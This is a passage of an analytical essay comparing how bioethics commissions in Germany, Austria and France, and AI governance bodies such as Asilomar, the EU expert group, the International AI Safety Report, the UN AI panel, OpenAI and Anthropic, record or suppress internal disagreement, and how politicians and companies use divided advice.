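4. Politicians then have to decide, and the public can see that they are deciding.

The two sociologists first drew this conclusion from a German decision about stem cells, which they discussed in *Scientific Policy Recommendations?* (2002). They then studied the Austrian commission, interviewing 18 of its 19 members. In 2010 they published a fuller comparison of the two countries, based on press releases and seven debates in the German parliament between 2001 and 2005. They concluded that German politicians acknowledged the experts' disagreement and used it to open a debate on fundamental questions, while Austrian politicians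 tried to turn it into a consensus.

### Fifteen to ten in Germany

In 2001, German law forbade scientists to destroy embryos for research but did not stop them from importing stem cells already taken from embryos abroad. The argument over imports began when Oliver Brüstle, a brain researcher in Bonn, applied for a grant to work on imported cells. If Parliament did nothing, imports would stay legal and unregulated.

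One of the two bodies that gave advice was a study commission of the Bundestag, made up of members of parliament (MPs) and outside experts. It set out the rival positions so that each MP could form a judgment, and wrote that nobody has a monopoly on being objectively right. Most of its members opposed imports.

The other was the National Ethics Council, or Nationaler Ethikrat, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had founded that year. Its report of 20 December 2001 listed nine arguments for imports and eleven against, and then four options. Fifteen members voted for temporary imports under strict conditions, and ten for rejecting imports for the time being. Members could also support a stronger option on their own side, so the 25 fell into four groups:

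| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Allow imports under strict conditions; producing the cells in Germany would be acceptable too | 9 |
| Allow imports under strict conditions | 6 |
| No imports for now; settle a list of open questions by the end of 2004 | 6 |
| Imports are wrong in principle | 4 |

Nearly half the council therefore voted only for one of the two moderate options. These twelve members had not necessarily rejected the stronger options, because the council planned to return to the basic questions later. But the table is much more informative than "15–10", which could also describe a council where fifteen members strongly supported imports and ten thought importing was complicity in killing.

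In the idw press release *Bonner Stammzellforscher Oliver Brüstle*, Brüstle welcomed the majority's opinion and said that "the members" had recognised the great medical potential of the research by their vote. However, ten members had voted against importing the cells. IMABE, a Catholic bioethics institute in Vienna, responded less favourably, remarking that the council had put irreconcilable views to a majority vote.

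### What Parliament decided

The Bundestag debated three cross-party motions on importing embryonic stem cells on 30 January 2002. Hermann Kues and his allies wanted to ban all imports. Ulrike Flach's group wanted to allow imports and, if the imported cells proved inadequate, to consider letting scientists produce cell lines in Germany. Margot von Renesse and Maria Böhmer proposed banning imports in principle, with an exception for cell lines that already existed on a fixed date. The cutoff was meant to ensure that German demand never gave anyone abroad a reason to destroy another embryo.

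The MPs had agreed to hold further ballots if no motion won a majority in the first. The complete ban led the first ballot, and Flach's motion came last with just over a hundred votes. Most of her supporters then seem to have switched to the compromise, which beat the ban by about 340 votes to 265. If the leading motion in the first ballot had won outright, Germany would have banned imports. Parliament passed the Stem Cell Act in April, with 1 January 2002 as the cut-off date.

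Jörg Tauss, who supported the winning motion, called it a compromise. Von Renesse denied this, saying nobody had needed to swallow anything unpleasant or say anything they found unbearable, and that the text was the result of an understanding. In Benjamin's terms, she was claiming an overlapping consensus. But she also described her allies as people who had wanted more and people who would have liked to say no, which sounds more like a compromise.

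In passing the Act, MPs broadly sided with the majority on the chancellor's ethics council over the majority on their own study commission. Stafford reported in *German ethics council under fire* that opposition politicians still wanted ethics advice to come from a body attached to Parliament. The later German Ethics Council was roughly such a body.

However, Parliament followed neither side of the council when it set a fixed cut-off date. All fifteen supporters of imports had rejected such a date. They thought German demand was too small to affect how many embryos scientists destroyed abroad, and that a date would exclude German researchers from later advances. The ten opponents mentioned a date only as one of many things to examine. Von Renesse acknowledged that scientists would have preferred a different rule, but said that the legislature decides such questions "and no scientist". This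 strongly supports Bogner and Menz, since the council's disagreement left Parliament room to choose something the council had not recommended.

Advice was divided again in 2007. The Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* contained three separate votes, one for amending the Stem Cell Act, one for reviewing it but keeping the cut-off date for cell lines, and one for moving the date. In 2008 Parliament moved it to 1 May 2007. René Röspel had warned in the 2002 debate that the old cell lines would prove inadequate and that "no, but" meant "yes, but later". He was one of the MPs who proposed the 2008 change, so he helped bring about what he had predicted.

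### Did MPs use the arguments?

Bogner and Menz found that German politicians mostly mentioned that the reports existed rather than what they recommended. A typical speaker praised the advisers' work, noted that they disagreed, and concluded that Parliament now had to decide. When speakers did mention a recommendation, they usually treated it either as confirming their own view or as an implausible departure from it. Few cited the experts as an authority, and doing so would not have worked well because an opponent could always quote the opposing position in the same report.

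Flach's speech fits this description. She mentioned both advisory bodies in a single sentence, which also said that the decision belonged to Parliament. She based her motion on a proposal from Germany's main research funding body. She also named the biologist Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and the research funder's president, Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, as supporters of importing cells. Both were members of the ethics council, but Flach cited Nüsslein-Volhard as a Nobel laureate and Winnacker as the head of a scientific organisation. She evidently thought those titles would be more persuasive. Kues and von Renesse, who spoke before her, mentioned neither report.

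The arguments in the reports were nevertheless all over the debate:

| Argument in the ethics council's report | Similar argument in Parliament |
|---|---|
| Importing cells could amount to moral approval of how they were produced. | Kues said that imports would approve the killing of embryos after the fact. |
| The embryos are already gone, and nobody can reverse that. | Böhmer wanted an exception only where the killing could no longer be undone. |
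| If the existing cell lines become unusable, imports may lead to the destruction of more embryos. | Röspel predicted growing pressure for fresh cell lines. |
| People who ban imports for the sake of consistency would also have to ban any resulting therapies. | Flach said that opponents of imports would have to withhold such medicines from patients. |

This doesn't prove that the MPs got these arguments from the council. They could have learned every argument in the table from talk shows and newspapers, where Germans had been arguing about stem cells for many months, and Bogner and Menz thought the reports contained hardly anything new.

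Advice can also have effects that nobody attributes to it. The sociologist Carol Weiss thought that social research often works by gradually changing how people see a problem. If the council's report helped MPs see imports as a separate question from producing the cells at home, it may have made the winning motion possible, and counting citations would miss this. Pichler, König and colleagues (2026), in *Science, Policy, and Advice*, introduce a collection of studies of advisory bodies and admit that none settles whether governments take up advice. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what a government would have done without the advice.

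### Eleven to eight in Austria

Austria's commission considered the narrower question of whether the European Union should fund research on embryonic stem cells in its 2002–2006 research programme. The commission's founding order required it to seek the greatest possible consensus. In the six pages it published in May 2002, all 19 members agreed on several points, including that the EU should give priority to research on adult stem cells and should not pay for reproductive cloning. They divided on embryonic stem cell research, with eleven members supporting funding under strict conditions (position A) and eight opposing it (position B).

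According to the interviews, one member wrote an early draft, and the others split into camps in response to it. The camps then met separately, and one member recalled spending whole evenings, for weeks, looking for wording that would offend nobody. A theologian wrote much of the case for funding, and several medical researchers with experience of stem cells were among the sceptics, so the split was not between scientists and non-scientists.

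The eight opponents disagreed with each other almost as much as with the majority. They included a Catholic moral theologian who thought embryos had an absolute status and a scientist who thought it was a mistake to concentrate on embryonic cells. They could have written two statements, but two minorities of four would have looked weaker than one of eight. So they left the embryo's status in the background and argued mainly that funding would be a slippery slope to producing embryos for research.

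One opponent on the commission told the interviewers that the paper omitted their main objection, which was that the EU was forcing a decision on countries that had never properly discussed the question, whereas the British had been debating it for twenty years. By the earlier definition, the commission suppressed this view, since nobody had persuaded the member to drop it. A commission can therefore publish its main disagreement and still leave out others.

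One condition in position A was that researchers should use only cell lines that existed before a certain date, as in Germany. The member who proposed it did not think it was necessary, but hoped it would win over some of the sceptics. It had the opposite effect. The date became the sceptics' best example of a slippery slope, because they thought that the old cell lines would turn out to be poor, that researchers would then demand new ones, and that by then it would be too late to object.

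Elisabeth Gehrer, the responsible minister, then voted against funding in Brussels. She had followed the eight, but she explained her vote with a condition set by the eleven, saying that the EU had not guaranteed a cut-off date. She could therefore present her decision as consistent with both positions. The person who proposed the cut-off date had thought it unnecessary and had offered it to make funding more acceptable, but it helped Gehrer justify her vote against funding.

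Bogner and Menz found that Austrian politicians usually took pieces of both the majority's and the minority's advice on embryos, left out the reasoning that made the pieces incompatible, and claimed to be following the commission. They did this to make a decision without appearing to make one.

### Choosing the convenient half

The Austrian case suggests an objection to Bogner and Menz. If experts are divided, a government can do what it already wanted to do and quote the experts who agree. Some of the eleven suspected that this had happened and that Gehrer had listened to the Catholic Church rather than to the commission.

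Bogner and Menz describe politicians and experts as using each other, with politicians gaining room to act and experts keeping their standing. None of the commission members they interviewed thought the government had to obey the commission. But if a split among members helps a minister avoid explaining her decision, it is hard to see how it makes that decision more legitimate.

The condition attached to position A also gave Gehrer freedom, as the split did. If all 19 members had signed position A, she could still have gone to Brussels, found no guarantee of a cut-off date, and voted against funding in the name of a unanimous commission. A conditional recommendation gives a government a way out if someone else controls whether the conditions are met. The eleven could have prevented this by stating what Austria should do if the EU refused to set a date. Some of them, including the man who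 had proposed the date, might have supported funding without one.

Dissent lets a government pick the advice it prefers, but it also makes that choice easier for others to see. Anyone who read the commission's six pages could see that the minister had sided with eight members against eleven. If the commission had instead negotiated a single text recommending funding "where adequate safeguards exist", her refusal would have seemed to follow its advice.

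### Are two countries enough?

German politicians may have been more open about disagreement than their Austrian counterparts because they had a free vote, rather than because Germans have a different attitude to experts. Hundreds of German MPs voted on a law as their consciences dictated, and many explained their votes in speeches. In Austria, one minister cast a vote in Brussels on a research budget. She represented a government and had no reason to describe her doubts in public.

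The theory is also difficult to refute. In 2005 Bogner and Menz presented both countries as examples of dissent helping politicians to act. In a later comparison they used Austria as the contrasting case, in which politicians hid the dissent, although the stem cell decision was the same. If dissent helps politicians whether they admit it or hide it, only a government that could not act at all would count against the theory.

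The comparison also did not measure legitimacy in the eyes of citizens. Speeches and press releases show how politicians justified their decisions, but not whether they convinced anybody. The closest evidence is Bentsen's Norwegian survey about court rulings, which did not settle whether people prefer a split court to a united one.

Switzerland's new national ethics commission, the NEK-CNE, warned on 19 September 2001 that importing stem cells could create pressures that would hinder settling the ethical question. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, was due to decide a week later. It went ahead and adopted criteria for supporting research on imported cells. The foundation could set aside the commission's order of priorities without choosing one faction's vote over another's.

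### Three later cases

Later decisions in Germany and France are a better test, because Bogner and Menz did not develop their theory from them.

In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that existing law did not forbid doctors from testing embryos for serious genetic defects before transferring them to the uterus. The following March, 13 members of the German Ethics Council supported allowing such tests within limits and 11 supported a ban. In July the Bundestag voted by 326 to 260 to allow them where there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. Flach and Peter Hintze, whose side had come last in 2002, led the winning group. The compromise, a narrower bill that Röspel supported, came last this time, so legislators do not always choose a compromise when their advisers are divided.

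This case fits the theory well. The council was almost evenly split, nobody could claim there was a settled ethical answer, and Parliament held a serious debate and a free vote. The result also matched the council's majority view, but the majority was so small that this could easily be a coincidence.

The council was much less divided about COVID-19. In December 2021, 20 members supported extending compulsory vaccination beyond health and care workers, and four opposed it. Thirteen of the 20 wanted it for all adults, and the other seven wanted it only for people at particular risk. In April 2022 the Bundestag voted 378 to 296 against a bill to make vaccination compulsory from the age of 60. The milder Omicron variant had spread in the meantime, so some MPs may have voted against the bill because the facts had changed, without disagreeing with the council's December advice.

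Bogner, in *What Expertise Does Politics Need in Times of Crisis?*, restated the theory more carefully during the pandemic. He argued that expert dissent shows politicians what is at stake, and how much room they have to choose, only if it is well reasoned and an institution coordinates it. The German council's four dissenters met this standard. But Parliament did not need them to see that it had a choice, since it rejected even the more limited version of what 20 members had recommended. A large majority of experts does not turn politicians into their assistants, though the second step of the argument suggests it might.

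France's national ethics committee mostly opposed assisted dying in 2013, but in September 2022 it concluded that there was an ethical way to allow it under strict conditions, along with better palliative care. Eight members added a reservation. They worried about passing such a law while many patients could not get palliative care, and about what vulnerable people would conclude from it about the value of their lives. Both supporters and opponents of a law could therefore find support in the opinion and its reservation.

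President Emmanuel Macron responded the same day by announcing a citizens' convention. About three-quarters of its 184 members later supported some form of assisted dying. The National Assembly passed a bill in May 2025 by 305 votes to 199. The Senate rejected it in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it again in February. The two chambers still disagreed almost three and a half years after the committee gave its opinion.

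| Question | Advice | What politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell imports, Germany, 2001–02 | 15–10 for imports; study commission mostly against | Allowed them, with a cut-off date the 15 had rejected |
| EU stem cell funding, Austria, 2002 | 11–8 for funding | Voted against funding |
| Embryo testing, Germany, 2011 | 13–11 for limited permission | Gave limited permission |
| Compulsory vaccination, Germany, 2021–22 | 20–4 for extending it | Rejected a bill for people aged 60 and over |
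| Assisted dying, France, from 2022 | In favour under strict conditions, with eight members' reservation | Assembly in favour, Senate against (February 2026) |

The narrowest majority in the table got the law it wanted, but the widest majority in Germany did not. The Warnock Committee's recommendations had followed much the same pattern in Britain. Half a dozen famous controversies, most of which ended in a free vote, are not enough to establish a firm rule. Advice may matter much more on questions that newspapers don't cover and on which few politicians have views of their own. But on questions that divide a country, these cases offer little evidence that a commission gains much influence by persuading its last few dissenters to sign.

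## How AI bodies handle disagreement now

When a commission gives a government divided advice, the government still has to defend its decision in public. By contrast, the company that builds an AI model usually writes the model's rules, trains the model on them and can change them without asking anybody. If the company drops a minority's view, there may be no parliamentary debate in which somebody can raise it again.

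Some AI bodies assess evidence, for example on whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Experiments could eventually settle that question. Others make value judgments, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults. People may still disagree about that once they have all the facts, so whoever writes the rule has to overrule somebody or let users choose.

### Agreement by survey at Asilomar

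In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers and executives to the Asilomar conference centre in California to find out whether they had a shared vision for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers collected opinions on managing AI from existing reports and condensed them into a list of principles.
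2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. Small groups discussed the list at Asilomar. They added principles, improved others and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one.
4. The organisers asked everyone which versions they supported, and kept those with at least 90% support.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles that passed a 90% agreement threshold. Gizmodo reported that the organisers had set the threshold and that the discussions were often contentious. Anyone can endorse the list on its web page, which has 5,720 signatures.

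The 90% threshold is close to a unanimity rule, but no single objector can block a principle. It applies to each principle separately, so it does not guarantee 90% support for the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support and objections to different principles were independent, only about 9% of the participants would have supported all 23 (0.9²³). The true share was probably higher, because some people object to many principles and others to none.

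The institute's account omits the versions that failed and their levels of support. Readers would learn more about the disputes from a principle that 85% of AI experts supported and 15% rejected than from one that nearly everyone supported.

The institute did print comments from people who had signed, and some of them agreed for different reasons. One principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed but wrote that "this principle bothers me". He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and that this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who use AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, thought people should assume that AI will become as capable as possible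 and prepare for that, so he and Weld could give a research funder opposite advice.

Another principle is that highly autonomous AI systems should align with "human values". Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, took this to include the values of the particular person working with the system. The principle does not specify whose values count when people's values conflict, and companies now have to decide this when they write rules for a chatbot.

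### How Europe lost its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of its few ethicists. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

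In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, written when the guidelines came out in April 2019, Metzinger writes that the chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". He says many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger had already written that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" in his slides for *AI at the service of society* (2019), from an event three weeks before publication.

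Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumers' organisation BEUC, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Digitaleurope represents Google, Apple and Microsoft, among others. A section on long-term risks by Metzinger and others was also dropped. Häggström (2019) confirms in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that late in the process he and Metzinger prepared text that did not reach the final version.

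All of these accounts come from people who lost the argument, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The other side may have had respectable reasons. Someone could oppose state scoring of citizens and still think absolute bans belong in law, where courts can define them, rather than in voluntary guidelines. EUobserver reported that many of the experts advising the EU had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, but those ties don't show that anyone argued in bad faith.

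According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. "Compromise" seems a fair description of the passage on weapons and scoring, since both stayed in the text as concerns. If the section on long-term risks was dropped entirely, the people who wrote it got nothing in return for signing.

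In the guidelines, the group stated that its members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement. This protects members from having to defend every sentence, but readers cannot tell whether a member objected to minor wording or wanted to ban a whole class of weapons. By the earlier test for suppression, the group suppressed the demand for absolute limits, although Metzinger made it public himself within a day or so. A one-page dissent would have shown the demand to everyone who read the guidelines.

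The agreed text gave the group little influence at first. In 2020, two of the group's ethics experts reported disappointment in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the European Commission's white paper on AI had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. The idea of red lines later returned in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits several uses of AI outright, including some forms of social scoring.

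### A right to object in the AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations. Britain commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023 and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Governments nominate its advisory panel, which initially had about thirty members.

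The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains rules for handling disagreement. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers, and the panel comments on their drafts. He and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree, and if they fail, he decides. The panel then sees a nearly final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

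The body aims for consensus, but the chair makes the final decision instead of holding a vote. A nominee cannot block the report or outvote the chair, but she can put an objection on record without anyone's support. This arrangement suits a body that assesses evidence, because a vote among government nominees would be a poor way to decide what a study found. It also puts a lot of trust in the chair.

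Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used the procedure twice in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He first objected that the tone was too negative. He thought policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could reduce the report's influence. He also asked future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and to discuss human rights assessments before developers build or release a system. He considered the lack of this last discussion a significant omission.

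Neither objection disputes a scientific finding. The first is about how to talk to politicians and the second is about which harms deserve attention, so a panel can divide over values even though it has no authority to choose them. It is useful to know that a government's nominee found the report too gloomy, and why, even if readers might have guessed that someone on the panel would. Other nominees may have kept their doubts to themselves because a signed objection appears beside the name of a country.

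The rules deal separately with disagreement among scientists outside the panel, requiring the report to state where experts agree, and where and why they do not. Seoighe was still on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, which followed the agreed procedures, according to the UK government (2025). He told an interviewer for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that much of the disagreement had been about how serious the risks were and how soon they might arrive. The main text can cover that kind of dispute by setting out the rival forecasts and the evidence for each, so readers do not need to know which nominee believed what.

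The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states in a notice at the front that its panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Over thirty countries and international organisations nominated panel members, but the United States did not. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. A government that stays away does not have to give a reason, whereas a footnote would have shown what, if anything, the United States objected to in the text.

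### Broad consensus at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also assesses evidence. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, but chose its members by vote in February 2026, according to Minkara. Digital Watch reported that the Assembly appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* adds that governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative help, so that rival UN agencies could not influence the panel's procedures or reports.

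The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's job as documenting both scientific consensus and scientific disagreement without prescribing policy. The panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, in summer 2026. In a disclaimer, the panel calls the content "a broad consensus among its members" and explains that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

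This is almost the formula the EU group used seven years earlier, and it has the same weakness. It would be true whether each of the 40 members disliked one minor sentence or 15 of them rejected a central finding. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel for presenting a smooth consensus when its mandate includes documenting disagreement. They saw this as part of the panel's wider failure to show that it is independent. The panel could fairly reply that the report was only preliminary and that its members had been in office for less than five months.

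Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more explicit procedure. Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council would review it. The council could add dissenting footnotes, and could change the wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment.

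The footnotes were a good idea, but letting two-thirds of the council amend the report would have been risky. The Oxford group meant the council to supply political legitimacy, and its members could have removed an inconvenient finding instead of adding a footnote to it. The experts would then have needed a right to dissent from their own report. The panel states in the disclaimer to the preliminary report that it had full discretion over the content. That avoids this problem but leaves experts in the minority with no visible way to object.

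Groups agree more easily when they only have to decide what to study. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is tiny can still support research on it, if only to show that they are right. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) followed a May meeting that aimed to increase investment in AI safety research. Its contributors included people from Huawei, Chinese universities and Japan's AI safety institute.

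### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI says it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.

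Each participant read between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but they had not read the Model Spec, so the figure does not measure how many of them approved of it. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as its researchers did in a follow-up study, someone who ranked answers at random would agree with the model about half the time. OpenAI also chose the requests. It acknowledged that the model might have misread the rules or picked up human preferences from its earlier training.

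The gaps were largest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the comments on these subjects into proposed changes, which went through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

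A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), lists what happened to the most disputed items:

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clearer permission | Adopted a clarification covering any politician, party or campaign |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Did not adopt it, because of the risk of mass political targeting |
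| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it | Postponed it until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI had a decent argument for overruling people on the second item. A participant who ranks one answer can judge whether it would be useful to her, but cannot easily judge what would happen if a campaign sent a million messages like it. OpenAI pointed out that the same applies to erotica, because participants ranked the answers without having to think about children's safety or emotional dependence.

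The later history of the erotica proposal suggests that public opinion was only one of several influences. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reported that he defended the decision after many people criticised it. By March 2026 the company was retreating. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) explained that tests had run into problems, including difficulty removing references to incest and bestiality, and that OpenAI now preferred to focus on business customers. The company had postponed, announced and backed away from the feature within about seven months, without giving the people it had surveyed a vote at any stage.

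To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled them and released its data. Few of the ethics commissions that held public hearings published as much detail about what the public told them.

### Two versions of the same disagreement

OpenAI's researchers later published the participants' reasons in two forms. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version, with about 15 criteria for a good answer to each request, and a core version that keeps up to four. For the core version, the researchers chose criteria that were highly rated and compatible with each other. The full version is rather like a range-of-views report, and the core version like a consensus report on the same meeting.

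One of the invented requests comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full version, two of the criteria with positive ratings are that the model should state a clear moral objection and that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold. Neither is in the core version, whose four criteria are that the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only adverts. These would probably produce a sensible answer, but someone who saw only them would not learn that people disagreed about whether a chatbot should judge its user.

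Selection can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Another request concerned the economic advantages of polygyny, a man's marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. Some criteria in the full version called for leaving out moral and religious commentary, one called for relevant Islamic context, and others called for a discussion of how polygyny affects women. The core version keeps gender equality but leaves out Islam. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants, few of whom are likely to have lived in rural Senegal.

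In a follow-up study with 982 people, the two versions predicted the group's overall ranking of new answers about equally well, putting 75% and 76% of pairs in the right order. This is reassuring for a company that wants to please people on average, but it does not show that the core version serves minorities equally well, because a small group's preferences have little effect on an average ranking.

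### Consensus inside a company

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose changes to the spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It does not explain how many of them have to approve, or what happens if the safety team and the product team cannot agree.

The company describes it as a pleasant surprise that "real consensus is often possible", especially when people write down the trade-offs precisely. Some ethics commissions did the opposite and reached agreement by choosing vaguer words. The company's experience resembles that of Toulmin, who found that people who disagree about principles can often agree about cases. The Model Spec includes many sample requests with good and bad answers, so colleagues can argue about whether a model should help with a business plan for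 a tobacco company (the Spec says it should, without a lecture) and leave aside how far to respect users' choices in general.

However, OpenAI's employees all chose to work there, the company can replace them, and they share an interest in its success, so the earlier warning about commissions of like-minded members also applies to them. Agreement across eight departments is better than agreement within one, but it is weak evidence of what a teacher in Kenya or an imam in Indonesia could accept.

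OpenAI can avoid some disputes by letting users who disagree each choose the behaviour they prefer. It divides its rules into hard limits, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users or developers can change. By default, ChatGPT should not be abusive, but a user who asks for a humorous insult can have one. As with embryo research, though, letting users choose does not satisfy someone who objects to what other people do, such as using a chatbot to write propaganda.

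### Anthropic's two consultations

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

The software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The groups agreed on most statements but split on some, including whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Anthropic published the results, including the disagreements, but trained an experimental model only on statements that had support across both groups. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle that drew on this exercise, about being understanding towards disabled people and accessible to them.

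Anthropic relied on experts for its new constitution, published in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. The software developer Willison (2026) counted fifteen named reviewers and noticed that two, the Irish bishop Paul Tighe and a priest from California with a computer science degree, were Catholic clergy.

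It is good that Anthropic named the reviewers, because readers can see who had a chance to comment and which traditions were missing. But a name in the acknowledgements shows only that someone gave feedback, not how much of the document they agreed with. In its announcement, Anthropic does not explain how it chose the reviewers, what they criticised, which criticisms it accepted or who decided when the authors disagreed. Lawfare has asked which outsiders may help shape the constitution.

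Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains choices that thoughtful people might reject. For example, Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even above acting ethically in other respects. Its reason is that training can go wrong and leave a model with mistaken beliefs or bad values that only people outside it could correct. A critic could reply that a company should not teach any agent to put its supervisors above its conscience. The constitution carefully explains Anthropic's reasons, but readers cannot tell from it whether any of the fifteen reviewers made this objection.

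Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for comments. These models may well have noticed ambiguities that people had missed, since they have to apply the text. However, their agreement is weak evidence that the values are right, because Anthropic had trained them on its earlier principles. They are like the members who copy the chair in the earlier calculation about signatures.

### Who prints the objections

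Meta's Oversight Board can settle a question of values and still publish the losing argument. It rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, including images made with AI, but it does not write rules for chatbots, so it is not strictly an AI body. Its members try to agree on each case and decide by majority if they cannot. Meta has promised to follow the rulings on individual posts but can reject the board's broader policy recommendations.

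In 2021, for example, the board upheld Meta's removal of a Dutch video in which a child met adults in blackface, dressed as the traditional character Zwarte Piet. The majority thought that allowing such images to accumulate would harm Black people. The decision was final, but the board also published the minority's view that there was too little evidence linking this video to harm to justify removing it.

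| Body | Task | How discussion ends | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference (2017) | Values | A survey, with 90% support needed | Organisers dropped what fell short and printed some signatories' comments |
| EU expert group (2018–19) | Values | Negotiation over one text | A general disclaimer |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence | The chair decides if the panel cannot agree | Panel members can have their objections printed |
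| UN scientific panel | Evidence | "Broad consensus" | A general disclaimer |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Values | Staff from several departments approve changes | OpenAI decides, and published its survey data |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Values | Votes across two groups of opinion | Anthropic left out divisive statements but published the results |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | Values | Anthropic decides | Anthropic named its reviewers |
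| Oversight Board | Values, for users' posts | Majority vote | The board prints minority views without names |

The panel behind the AI Safety Report has the clearest right to object, but it only assesses evidence. The two companies that choose values for their own models give their reviewers or staff no comparable right, although there is more reason to expect lasting disagreement about values than about evidence.

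The obstacle to publishing dissent is probably commercial, since few companies want to publish the best arguments against their own product. The need for a single text to train a model on is a less likely explanation. Parliament also needed a single law on embryo research, and it passed one despite the Warnock Committee's three dissents. Anthropic could train Claude on one constitution and publish its reviewers' objections in a separate document, and OpenAI could do the same with objections from its staff.

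## Methods that carry disagreement into an AI system

A company can make a chatbot follow its chosen values in two ways. It can train the model on them, typically by having people compare pairs of answers and making the preferred kind more likely. It can also write them into the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Either way, the values take effect in millions of conversations as soon as the company releases the model, whereas a commission's advice changes nothing until politicians act on it.

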